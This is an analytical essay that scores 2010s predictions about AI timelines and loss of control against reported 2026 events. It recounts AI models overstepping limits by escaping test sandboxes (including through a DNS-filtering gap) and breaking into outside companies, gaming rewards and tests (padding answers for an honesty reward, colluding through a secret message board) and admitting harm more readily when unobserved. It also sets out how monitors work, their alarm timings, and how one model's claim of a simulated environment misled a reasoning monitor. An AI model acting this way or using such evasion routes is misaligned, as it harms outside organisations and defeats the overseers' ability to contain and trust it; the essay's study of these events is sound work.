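The assessment found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempt to conceal what the models had done. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it did admit possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer, but the models' actions and reasoning during the incidents were visible in the transcripts.

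Nobody had been reading those transcripts closely enough. Anthropic found the January Opus 4.6 incident in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The earliest of the other incidents dated from April. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either. Computers had done something alarming and no one noticed for months, though the machine takeover Schmidt had imagined would be harder to miss than a break-in.

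Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. Other developers had problems too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into three companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had reported. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

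### Careful in some places, exposed in others

The companies paid at least some attention to the danger. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and padding its answers with disclaimers to collect a reward for honesty. The company threw away three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught the model these habits. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults, such as loopholes that rewarded cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

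An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of what this work may have prevented. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on, and in simulated tests it broke out of its isolated environment and attacked outside companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Simulations may not predict real behaviour, and the company was judging its own precautions, but the results are reasonable evidence that early work on safeguards was worth doing.

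All this is close to what Horvitz had in mind. But Anthropic acknowledged that the work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For those it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When somebody got that wrong, no other safeguard was in place. Human reviewers had also weakened the checks on training by dismissing some automated warnings as false alarms.

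OpenAI's testing had similar gaps. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in ways that tests before deployment had not caught, so OpenAI suspended staff access to it and built new tests. When OpenAI replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

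In August OpenAI said it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the models its staff used and on its most advanced models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models attempt tasks and receive rewards. In October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

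Horvitz had spoken of how developers would "field" AI systems, meaning put them into use. The companies were most careful with models they were preparing to release, but the break-ins happened earlier, during tests meant to find out whether a model was dangerous.

LeCun's comparison with brakes has the same gap. He assumed that nobody sensible would leave out the safeguards, but OpenAI and Anthropic had a sensible reason to test a model without them, which was to see what it could do when they were off. Containing the model then depended entirely on the isolation of the test environment.

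### Machines that watch machines

LeCun's second machine now exists in a modest form. OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. In August OpenAI said the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

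Anthropic ran its new monitors on records of past incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the worst case because Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor therefore classified its actions as causing no real harm.

This case differs from the contest LeCun described, because Mythos 5 was not a superintelligence and he had assumed that the defender would have similar computing power. But his reason for confidence was that a specialised machine always beats a general one, and here a general model's excuses misled a specialised monitor. More computing power would not obviously help a monitor that relies on the wrong account of events. Using several monitors that relied on different evidence did help.

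Speed also matters. Under OpenAI's August rules, the monitoring system was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alarms, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false before they were expected to pause the activity. A model could keep going for about an hour, roughly as long as Mythos 5's package was online. Anthropic's new classifier for cybersecurity tests blocks a suspicious action before it runs. By November OpenAI had also automated its response to some alarms. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

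LeCun's claim that developers could correct bad behaviour after seeing it has held up better. In a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to say how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic also reduced the fault without fully understanding it, as it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

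### When companies stopped, and why

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks during the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic had also paused some tests and training. But in a risk report published days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, it argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

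OpenAI's first round of repairs was not enough. On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical addresses, and escaped from a restricted training environment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October. It reacted far faster than it had earlier in the year. But the escape came only a month after OpenAI had described its new barriers between models and the internet, and the kill switch reportedly failed during the escape.

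During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company's researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". By then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was warning that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems.

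OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on the day the company announced that delay. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that standard aspirational. Dietterich and Horvitz had asked for a high degree of assurance in 2015, and eleven years later a leading developer was still working out how to provide it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November, with rules that require frontier training to run without live internet access.

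Anthropic then changed its position. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. At the end of November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted better security and alignment than it had, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

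This is probably the best example of the behaviour Horvitz predicted, because the company gave up time in a close race before anything had gone wrong with the model. The benefit may be small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Forecasters at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

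The table sets the main measures of 2026 beside what came before them.

| Measure | Developer | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded three days of training (February) | Anthropic | Signs of cheating in training |
| Froze and checked training tasks (April) | Anthropic | Faulty tasks were outpacing the reviewers |
| Added live blocking to cybersecurity tests (August) | Anthropic | Break-ins at outside organisations |
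| Extended monitoring of training runs (August) | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack, and evidence of Astra's hacking ability |
| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI | Researchers raised concerns before release |
| Took frontier training offline (by November) | OpenAI | The escape of 20 September |
| Delayed the next model's pretraining (November) | Anthropic | No incident with that model |

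Four of the seven came before the model or training run involved was known to have caused any harm outside the company. The other three, which dealt most directly with keeping models inside their tests, came after models had got out.

These measures did not reassure everyone inside the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. We can't tell from anonymous accounts how common these views are, but the staff worked more closely with the safeguards than anyone who had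 promised them in the 2010s.

### Two readings of the same year

Whether the safeguards argument held up depends on how serious a failure must be to count against it. Control incidents have happened at several companies, and gaps in oversight are well documented, often by the developers themselves. There is no known case of a lasting loss of control.

| Who and when | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
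| Horvitz, 2015 | People will not lose control of AI | Lasting loss: right so far. Control incidents: wrong |
| Horvitz, 2015 | Developers will be "very proactive" | Too vague to score; fairer about releases than about tests |
| Schmidt, quoted in 2017 | People would notice a takeover and switch the machines off | Not yet due |
| Obama, 2016 | Later generations will see general AI coming | Loose definition: wrong. Strict: not yet due |
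| Shermer, 2017 | There is plenty of time to build fail-safes | Too vague to score |
| LeCun, 2019 | Developers can correct a machine's objectives as faults emerge | Right so far |
| LeCun, 2019 | A specialised second machine will win "every time" | Not yet due |
| Etzioni, 2020 | There will be ample time after the first warning sign | Loose definition: doubtful. Strict: right so far |

A defender of Horvitz can make a good case from the events of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing failures, and Anthropic told the victims it could reach about intrusions they had not noticed. Anthropic also corrected its account when further work showed that the account had been too generous to its model, and it agreed to let METR investigate. Both companies paused valuable work. By September OpenAI was responding to an escape on the day it happened, whereas earlier in the year its staff had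 taken weeks to notice that models were colluding. Companies in other industries have handled accidents much worse.

The case against Horvitz is that he expected developers to be proactive, but they took the most basic containment measures only after something had gone wrong. Some of these measures, such as checking that a supposedly sealed test has no internet connection, required no new science. Discovery also depended partly on luck. Anthropic began its search because of a disclosure by OpenAI, a competitor, and might otherwise have taken much longer to find the January incident. A company that had not searched its records, or had kept quiet about what it found, would look safer than either Anthropic or OpenAI.

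The second reading fits the evidence on containment better, and the first fits what happened after each discovery. Developers can recover from catching failures of this size late, which is why LeCun's account of airliners and seat belts has held up so far. It would not hold up if a failure were irreversible or if models began to hide what they did. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching transcripts in which the models had openly recorded what they were doing.

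## Did the people who warned about losing control predict any better?

People who warned about AI in the 2010s also made some predictions that can be checked. Elon Musk's had one of the nearest deadlines. In November 2014 he commented on the website Edge that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was within five years, or "10 years at most". The comment soon disappeared. His spokespeople confirmed that it was genuine but said he had meant it as a private email to the site's founder, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

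Musk's ten years ended in November 2024. He had excluded narrow AI, and by then no system more general than that had done anything that clearly fits his description. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face 20 months after that date. On the most natural reading, Musk was wrong, though not by much, and he could reply that he had spoken only of a risk. His comment barely qualifies for this record, since he wasn't a researcher and hadn't meant to publish it.

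The rest of the comment has held up better. *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a forum post, preserved more of the text. In it, Musk acknowledged that the leading AI companies took safety seriously and believed they could keep bad superintelligences from "escaping into the Internet", but he was not convinced. In 2026, models at several companies reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be isolated. None was a superintelligence, so Musk had identified a real weakness but overestimated how capable a machine would have to be to exploit it.

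### Legg's 2028 and Kurzweil's 2029

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had predicted since 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he gave a range of probabilities instead of a single year. His most likely year was still 2025, his average was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. In 2011 he still centred his forecast on 2028 but allowed for a longer wait, giving a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

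Carl Shulman, who also worried about AI risk, objected in the comments under the 2009 post. He thought Legg could not be 90% sure of an 18-year window without explaining why other well-informed people disagreed, such as Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right."

Legg later said that his forecast was log-normal, with a long tail of late dates. A log-normal curve that starts in 2010, peaks in 2025 and averages 2028 reaches its halfway point at about the end of 2026, so his numbers implied roughly an even chance that human-level AI would arrive by then.

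Opinion was also divided that autumn on whether AGI had arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge whether it had arrived. Both spoke to Information Age for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

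Legg's forecast, made 17 years ahead, came within about two years under the loose definition of general AI, and it isn't due yet under the strict one. He has since defined his own milestone, "minimal AGI", as a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He would accept that a system had reached it if teams with full access searched for months and found no weak points. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after that. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, also thought AGI was still two to three years away, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

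Legg predicted in 2009 that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny it. In 2026 sceptics did deny that it had arrived, but they would have said the same if it hadn't, so he gets no credit for this prediction.

Legg deserves more credit for his reasons. He argued that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle and that the remaining problem was finding the right algorithms. He guessed that within ten years neural networks that learn to generate patterns would be good enough to do the work of the brain's cortex, and he thought reinforcement learning would also be important. Developers built the models of 2026 by training very large generative networks and then applying reinforcement learning. However, several other methods on his list of promising ones produced little. He also expected supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020, but the first public machine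 to do so on the standard test arrived in 2022.

He made the same kind of error with a nearer milestone. In December 2011 he expected that within eight years there would be an "impressive proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came close in May 2022, about two and a half years late. It could play video games, caption images, chat and move a robot arm, but it couldn't process sound.

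In an interview with Thompson (2017), published as *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, Ray Kurzweil said he had consistently given 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999, and that expert opinion had been moving towards him. By his account, the experts' consensus was hundreds of years at first, 50 years in 2006, and 20 to 30 years by 2017. His figure for 2006 was too low, because most experts then expected a longer wait or thought it would never happen, but he was right that estimates were getting shorter.

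Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass "a valid Turing test" by the end of 2029. His 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor sets out rules for such a test, including two-hour interviews. ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from September 2026, confirms that he is keeping to the 2029 deadline. He has been less consistent about 2045, when he expects people to merge with AI. In 2017 he said this would multiply human intelligence a billionfold, as Galeon and Reedy (2017) reported in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, but the 2026 report gives the figure as a millionfold.

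### Expecting AI soon and fearing it

Kurzweil is an optimist about AI, although he told Thompson that "intelligence is inherently uncontrollable" and that no subroutine would keep it benign. Many of the people with the shortest timelines were optimists. Two surveys in *Timeline of AI timelines*, a list of dated forecasts, show this fairly clearly. In August 2011, nearly half of 60 people at a conference for researchers trying to build AGI expected it before 2030, and about 85% thought it would benefit humanity. Seven months earlier, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the risks, had polled a conference on AGI's impacts, and the median answer gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050.

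In January 2015, in the same week as Horvitz's reassurance, Bill Gates said on Reddit that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to take over many jobs first without being superintelligent, and thought their intelligence would become a concern only "a few decades after that". Gates and Horvitz disagreed less about timing than Crowe (2015) suggested in *Bill Gates*, which set their statements side by side as a contradiction.

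In June 2016 Gates said that human-level AI would take at least five times as long as Kurzweil claimed. Kurzweil's date was 13 years away, so Gates's estimate was at least 65 years, or 2081 at the earliest. That is 20 years later than the estimate from machine-learning researchers surveyed the same year, who as a group were much less worried than Gates. Gates also seems to have been wrong to expect that AI would be able to do people's jobs before it became a concern. The models that attacked Hugging Face were already a concern, but even newer models could not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

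Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. His own poll put the chance of waiting beyond 2075 at 10%, which he thought was too low. In 1998 he had argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, so he had become more cautious about dates just before progress sped up. In 2014, writers at MIRI also expected general AI later than many AI scientists did. MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) had advised readers to take any predicted date "with a large grain of salt" and to widen their confidence intervals.

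People often missed this in the public debate at the time. Journalists answered Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking by quoting AI researchers who said that human-level AI was a long way off. The 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* replied that leaders of the AI risk movement also thought it was a long way off. It also listed prominent AI researchers who took the danger seriously, including Legg, Stuart Russell and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. At the Puerto Rico conference that January, Sutton said there was a significant chance of human-level AI within his listeners' lifetimes and that such machines "will not be under our control".

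Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, mostly declined to give dates, but in January 2017 he made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who published the terms on his blog. Caplan paid him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet will be easy to settle, but it is weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought that outcome was. The terms amount to a 13-year loan at 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone who needed money might have accepted without expecting any disaster.

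| Who and when | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 and 2011 | Human-level AI, most likely in 2025 and on average in 2028 | Loose definition: close. Strict: not yet due |
| Legg, 2011 | An impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years | Wrong, by about two and a half years |
| Musk, 2014 | Serious danger within ten years at most | Wrong on the natural reading |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Surveyed experts gave too little weight to late dates | Loose definition: doubtful. Strict: not yet due |
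| Gates, 2015 | Machines take many jobs decades before their intelligence is a concern | Wrong if control incidents count; not yet due for superintelligence |
| Sutton, 2015 | Human-level machines will not be under human control | Loose definition: wrong so far. Strict: not yet due |
| Gates, 2016 | No human-level AI before about 2081 | Loose definition: wrong. Strict: right so far |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | A bet that AI will end the world before 2030 | Not yet due |
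| Kurzweil, 2017 | A machine passes a valid Turing test by 2029 | Not yet due |

The warnings of Gates, Bostrom and MIRI could be sound even if the dates they predicted were too late. Someone who wants a bridge inspected because they expect it to fail in 50 years is still right to want the inspection if it fails in ten.

### Insiders were early about jobs and late about software

Legg's and Musk's failed predictions were both too early, which might suggest that people close to AI research always expect too much too soon. Confident forecasts about narrower systems are a partial test of that idea.

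In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later The New York Times found that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, though it used AI widely to sharpen images and flag possible problems. Hinton said he had been thinking only of reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading images is only part of the job, since radiologists also talk to other doctors and patients, and a hospital has to trust a machine before it can replace them. Car executives made a similar mistake about driverless cars. By Brooks's count, none of their promised dates from 2017 had been met.

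Hinton expected too much of AI in hospitals, but in the same decade he underestimated progress toward general AI. When he left Google in 2023 and began warning about the technology, he said he had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. The 2016 survey also erred in both directions, with forecasts that were too early for some games and far too late for mathematics.

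Near-term predictions do seem to put AI progress too early. The blogger jessicata, who scores a selection of AI forecasts each year, found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated progress. People who publish such forecasts are more likely to expect something dramatic, so the selection probably exaggerates this tendency. Some of the misses were narrow. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. A researcher who had given the same event a 1% chance would have scored far better for 2025, but that forecast would have been much less useful to anyone planning for 2026.

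### What kind of trouble they expected

The two groups also disagreed about why a machine would cause trouble and what the trouble would look like, so their predictions can be compared on these points as well as on dates. The table simplifies both groups' positions, since neither group had a single view.

| Question | People who reassured | People who warned | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
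| When would general AI arrive? | From "decades" to centuries | From 2025 to after 2081 | Loose definition: 2026. Strict: not yet |
| Why would a system defy people? | It has no will, so it wouldn't | Defiance would help it reach its goal | Models went out of bounds mostly to finish assigned tasks |
| Would developers contain it? | Yes, or they would soon correct it | They might fail, perhaps for good | Models escaped from tests, and developers regained control |
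| How would progress go? | Gradually | Often, a sudden leap by one self-improving machine | Fast progress at several companies, directed by people |
| How bad would it get? | People stay in command | Possibly extinction | Limited harm, no lasting loss of control |

The people who warned about losing control did better on the second question. The mathematician I. J. Good and, later, Steve Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell supplied most of the theory behind their warnings. Omohundro had argued for what became known as instrumental convergence before the decade began, in his paper *Basic AI Drives*. Models that broke into outside companies to pass a test are a small but recognisable example of this. A reader of that literature would have been less surprised by the events of 2026 than someone who expected machines without a survival instinct to stay within bounds.

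On the fourth question, many of them have so far been wrong about the route. In the 1960s Good described an intelligence explosion that began with one "ultraintelligent machine", and much of the later writing also described a single system pulling ahead of everyone. In 2026 the models at four rival companies broke into real systems within months of one another, and none had redesigned itself first. People had made them more capable by training them on more data with more computing power.

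Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. The break-ins that Anthropic investigated don't fit this, because the models didn't try to hide what they were doing. The OpenAI models that cheated on tests through a secret message board fit a little better, because they were concealing something. But the cheating was aimed at a higher score, and there is no sign that the models were waiting for a chance to seize power.

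Some people who warned about losing control had not assumed a single machine. Legg thought in 2011 that the team that built a human-level system would probably scale it up well beyond human level, and that the machine would improve itself only afterwards. He also feared "some kind of arms race" if companies or governments began to panic in secret. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter thought a society of many interacting agents was the default, and his colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber expected systems with different goals to compete. OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem were closer to Hutter's society than to Good's machine, though they were cooperating on a task people had set.

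David McAllester, who had chaired the AAAI panel's subgroup on control, came closest to describing the stage AI seems to be at in 2026. He believed that self-improving machines would be extremely dangerous, but he also wrote that the early stages of general AI "will be safe" and would serve as a test bed for ways to keep later systems friendly. Developers have indeed learned a great deal from their failures in these early stages, but the stages have not been safe for everyone, because models broke into some companies' computers.

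Some of the best descriptions of what went wrong came from people who expected humans to stay in control. The research that Horvitz and Dietterich called for in 2015 covered both causes of the 2026 break-ins, misconfigured tests and models that pursued their tasks too far. In its submission to the White House, AAAI anticipated the problem of speed and scale. These people had thought carefully about how real systems fail, and that seems to have helped them more than being in either camp.

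Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about machines much more capable than any that existed in 2026, so a year without a takeover by weaker machines hardly tests their worst scenario. But a government that had prepared only for a sudden takeover would have had few plans for months of smaller break-ins.

### Too few claims for a ranking

Only two of the warnings and short timelines graded here, Musk's ten years and Legg's proto-AGI, had deadlines that passed before December 2026, and both predictions were too early. The AAAI fellows who ruled out superintelligence within ten years were right. So was the AI100 panel when it said that nobody would soon build a machine with lasting goals of its own, if "soon" meant five years. Counting only expired deadlines, the people who reassured made two correct predictions and the people who warned made none, though Russell, who also warned about losing control,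 was one of the fellows.

The ranking depends more on how general AI is defined than on anything the forecasters did. If forecasts of general AI are included and judged by the loose definition, the ranking reverses. Legg then has the best long-range forecast in the record, and the White House letter's forecast that general AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years looks poor. Gates, who was worried, does about as badly as anyone. Under the strict definition, most of these forecasts cannot be judged yet.

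Even Legg's success is hard to judge. About 30 of the people at the 2011 conference expected AGI before 2030, and hardly anyone remembers their names. With that many forecasts, one was likely to be close. Unlike most of the others, Legg held to his date in public for years and gave probabilities. But if he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, that forecast gets the same Brier score, 0.25, whether or not AGI arrived.

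Forecasts about control are even rarer. Yudkowsky's bet is the only claim here that both has a deadline and concerns an irreversible disaster, and he can't lose it before 2030.

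## Why did forecasts miss, and do newer ones miss in the same way?

Hundreds of researchers expected too little of AI in mathematics, and several car executives expected too much of driverless cars. Luck could explain one good forecast like Shane Legg's, but it can't easily explain errors shared by so many people. People have offered several other explanations.

### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in The Times. By the usual account, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk the next day. In this reaction, an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, each of which can set off another atom. Dafoe and Russell used the episode to argue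 against Etzioni, and Russell often cites it as a warning against relying on experts who say something can't be done.

Rutherford was right about the method physicists were using. They split atoms by firing protons at them, and because nearly all the protons missed, the process used far more energy than it released. Szilard was thinking of neutrons, which have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, in Rutherford's laboratory.

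The story shows that a great expert can be confidently wrong about his own subject, and that nobody can tell from the state of the field how close the missing idea is. It can't show how often this happens. People retell it because it is striking, and they forget the many times an expert dismissed an idea that came to nothing. History will contain at least one story this striking whether experts are wrong in 1% of such dismissals or 50%.

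The timing is also less alarming than it sounds. On his walk in 1933, Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after the walk. Language models also took years to develop, and the transformer was published five years before ChatGPT came out.

### Explanations that fit only part of the record

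Rutherford judged the future by the methods then in use. The White House council did much the same in 2016, when it treated the expansion of narrow AI as a dead end. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, withdrew a similar judgement. In 2025 he had suspected that language models were the wrong tool for forecasting, but he changed his mind after they began solving important open problems in mathematics. Judging by present methods worked very well for Rodney Brooks's forecasts about driverless cars, however. Expecting new methods didn't prevent error, since Andrew Ng thought that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas and still spoke of it taking centuries.

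Another explanation is that specialists knew their own subject but not what larger models would be able to do in it. *Wave 2* (2025), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives two examples. One expert wrote that AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do creative mathematics "at all". Another quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, as saying in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved one of those problems 15 months later. But in a 2022 tournament, AI experts' forecasts about AI were closer to what happened than those of people chosen for their general forecasting skill.

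Armstrong and Sotala's explanation, a lack of feedback, is convincing for forecasts of general AI but less so for an error that came to light within weeks. In a LEAP survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. A comment under the post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved only five problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks in percentages, but GPT-5.2 still reached the median forecast for 2030 in less than a year.

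Professional or commercial interest could explain the forecasts of the car executives and the US Chamber of Commerce, but not that of Demis Hassabis. In January 2025 he said that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, perhaps within a year and a half. OpenAI's AI, not DeepMind's, solved one 20 months later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Advances they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months. Superforecasters (people selected for a strong record in short-range forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, but he rates his own forecasts as too slow as well.

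Commercial interest could still distort what companies say about control. A company gains when customers believe its product is both powerful and safe, so the same motive would lead it to overstate capability and understate danger. Accurate claims about capability are therefore no evidence that commercial interest hasn't affected its claims about safety.

Finally, some people responded to a film plot instead of the technical argument, as Zador and LeCun's title, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, suggests. But the researchers surveyed in 2016 had read a summary of Russell's argument, and most still thought other work was more valuable. The influence of films can't explain that view, or why the same researchers gave AI so little chance in a mathematics contest.

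None of these explanations can be tested properly on famous quotations, because anyone can pick the quotations that suit them. Tournaments and panels are better evidence because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers.

### A tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, worked in teams for four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

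By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
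| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group gave any of these results an even chance. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84.

The experts may have done better than the superforecasters on AI partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field. The same tendency made experts' forecasts about climate technology less accurate. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

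Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules tend to predict well. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

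The tournament's long-range forecasts about AI aren't due yet. Hadshar, who wrote them up with the institute, reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. AI experts gave 9% for 2030, but only five of them answered. The question has a named judge, but the result depends on one man's opinion. In a survey after the tournament, a larger group of superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of general AI by 2070, defined mainly as cheap systems that could fully replace human labour. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the definition made a big difference.

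Some participants anticipated the error. One team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". Another recorded the view that scaling alone could produce general AI, while others reported experts' doubts that deep learning would ever produce it. Over months of structured argument, participants raised the right considerations but didn't give them enough weight.

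### What experts said about the Millennium Prize

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy. LEAP collects numerical forecasts and sets its resolution criteria in advance, so it avoids many of the faults of forecasts from the 2010s. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem.

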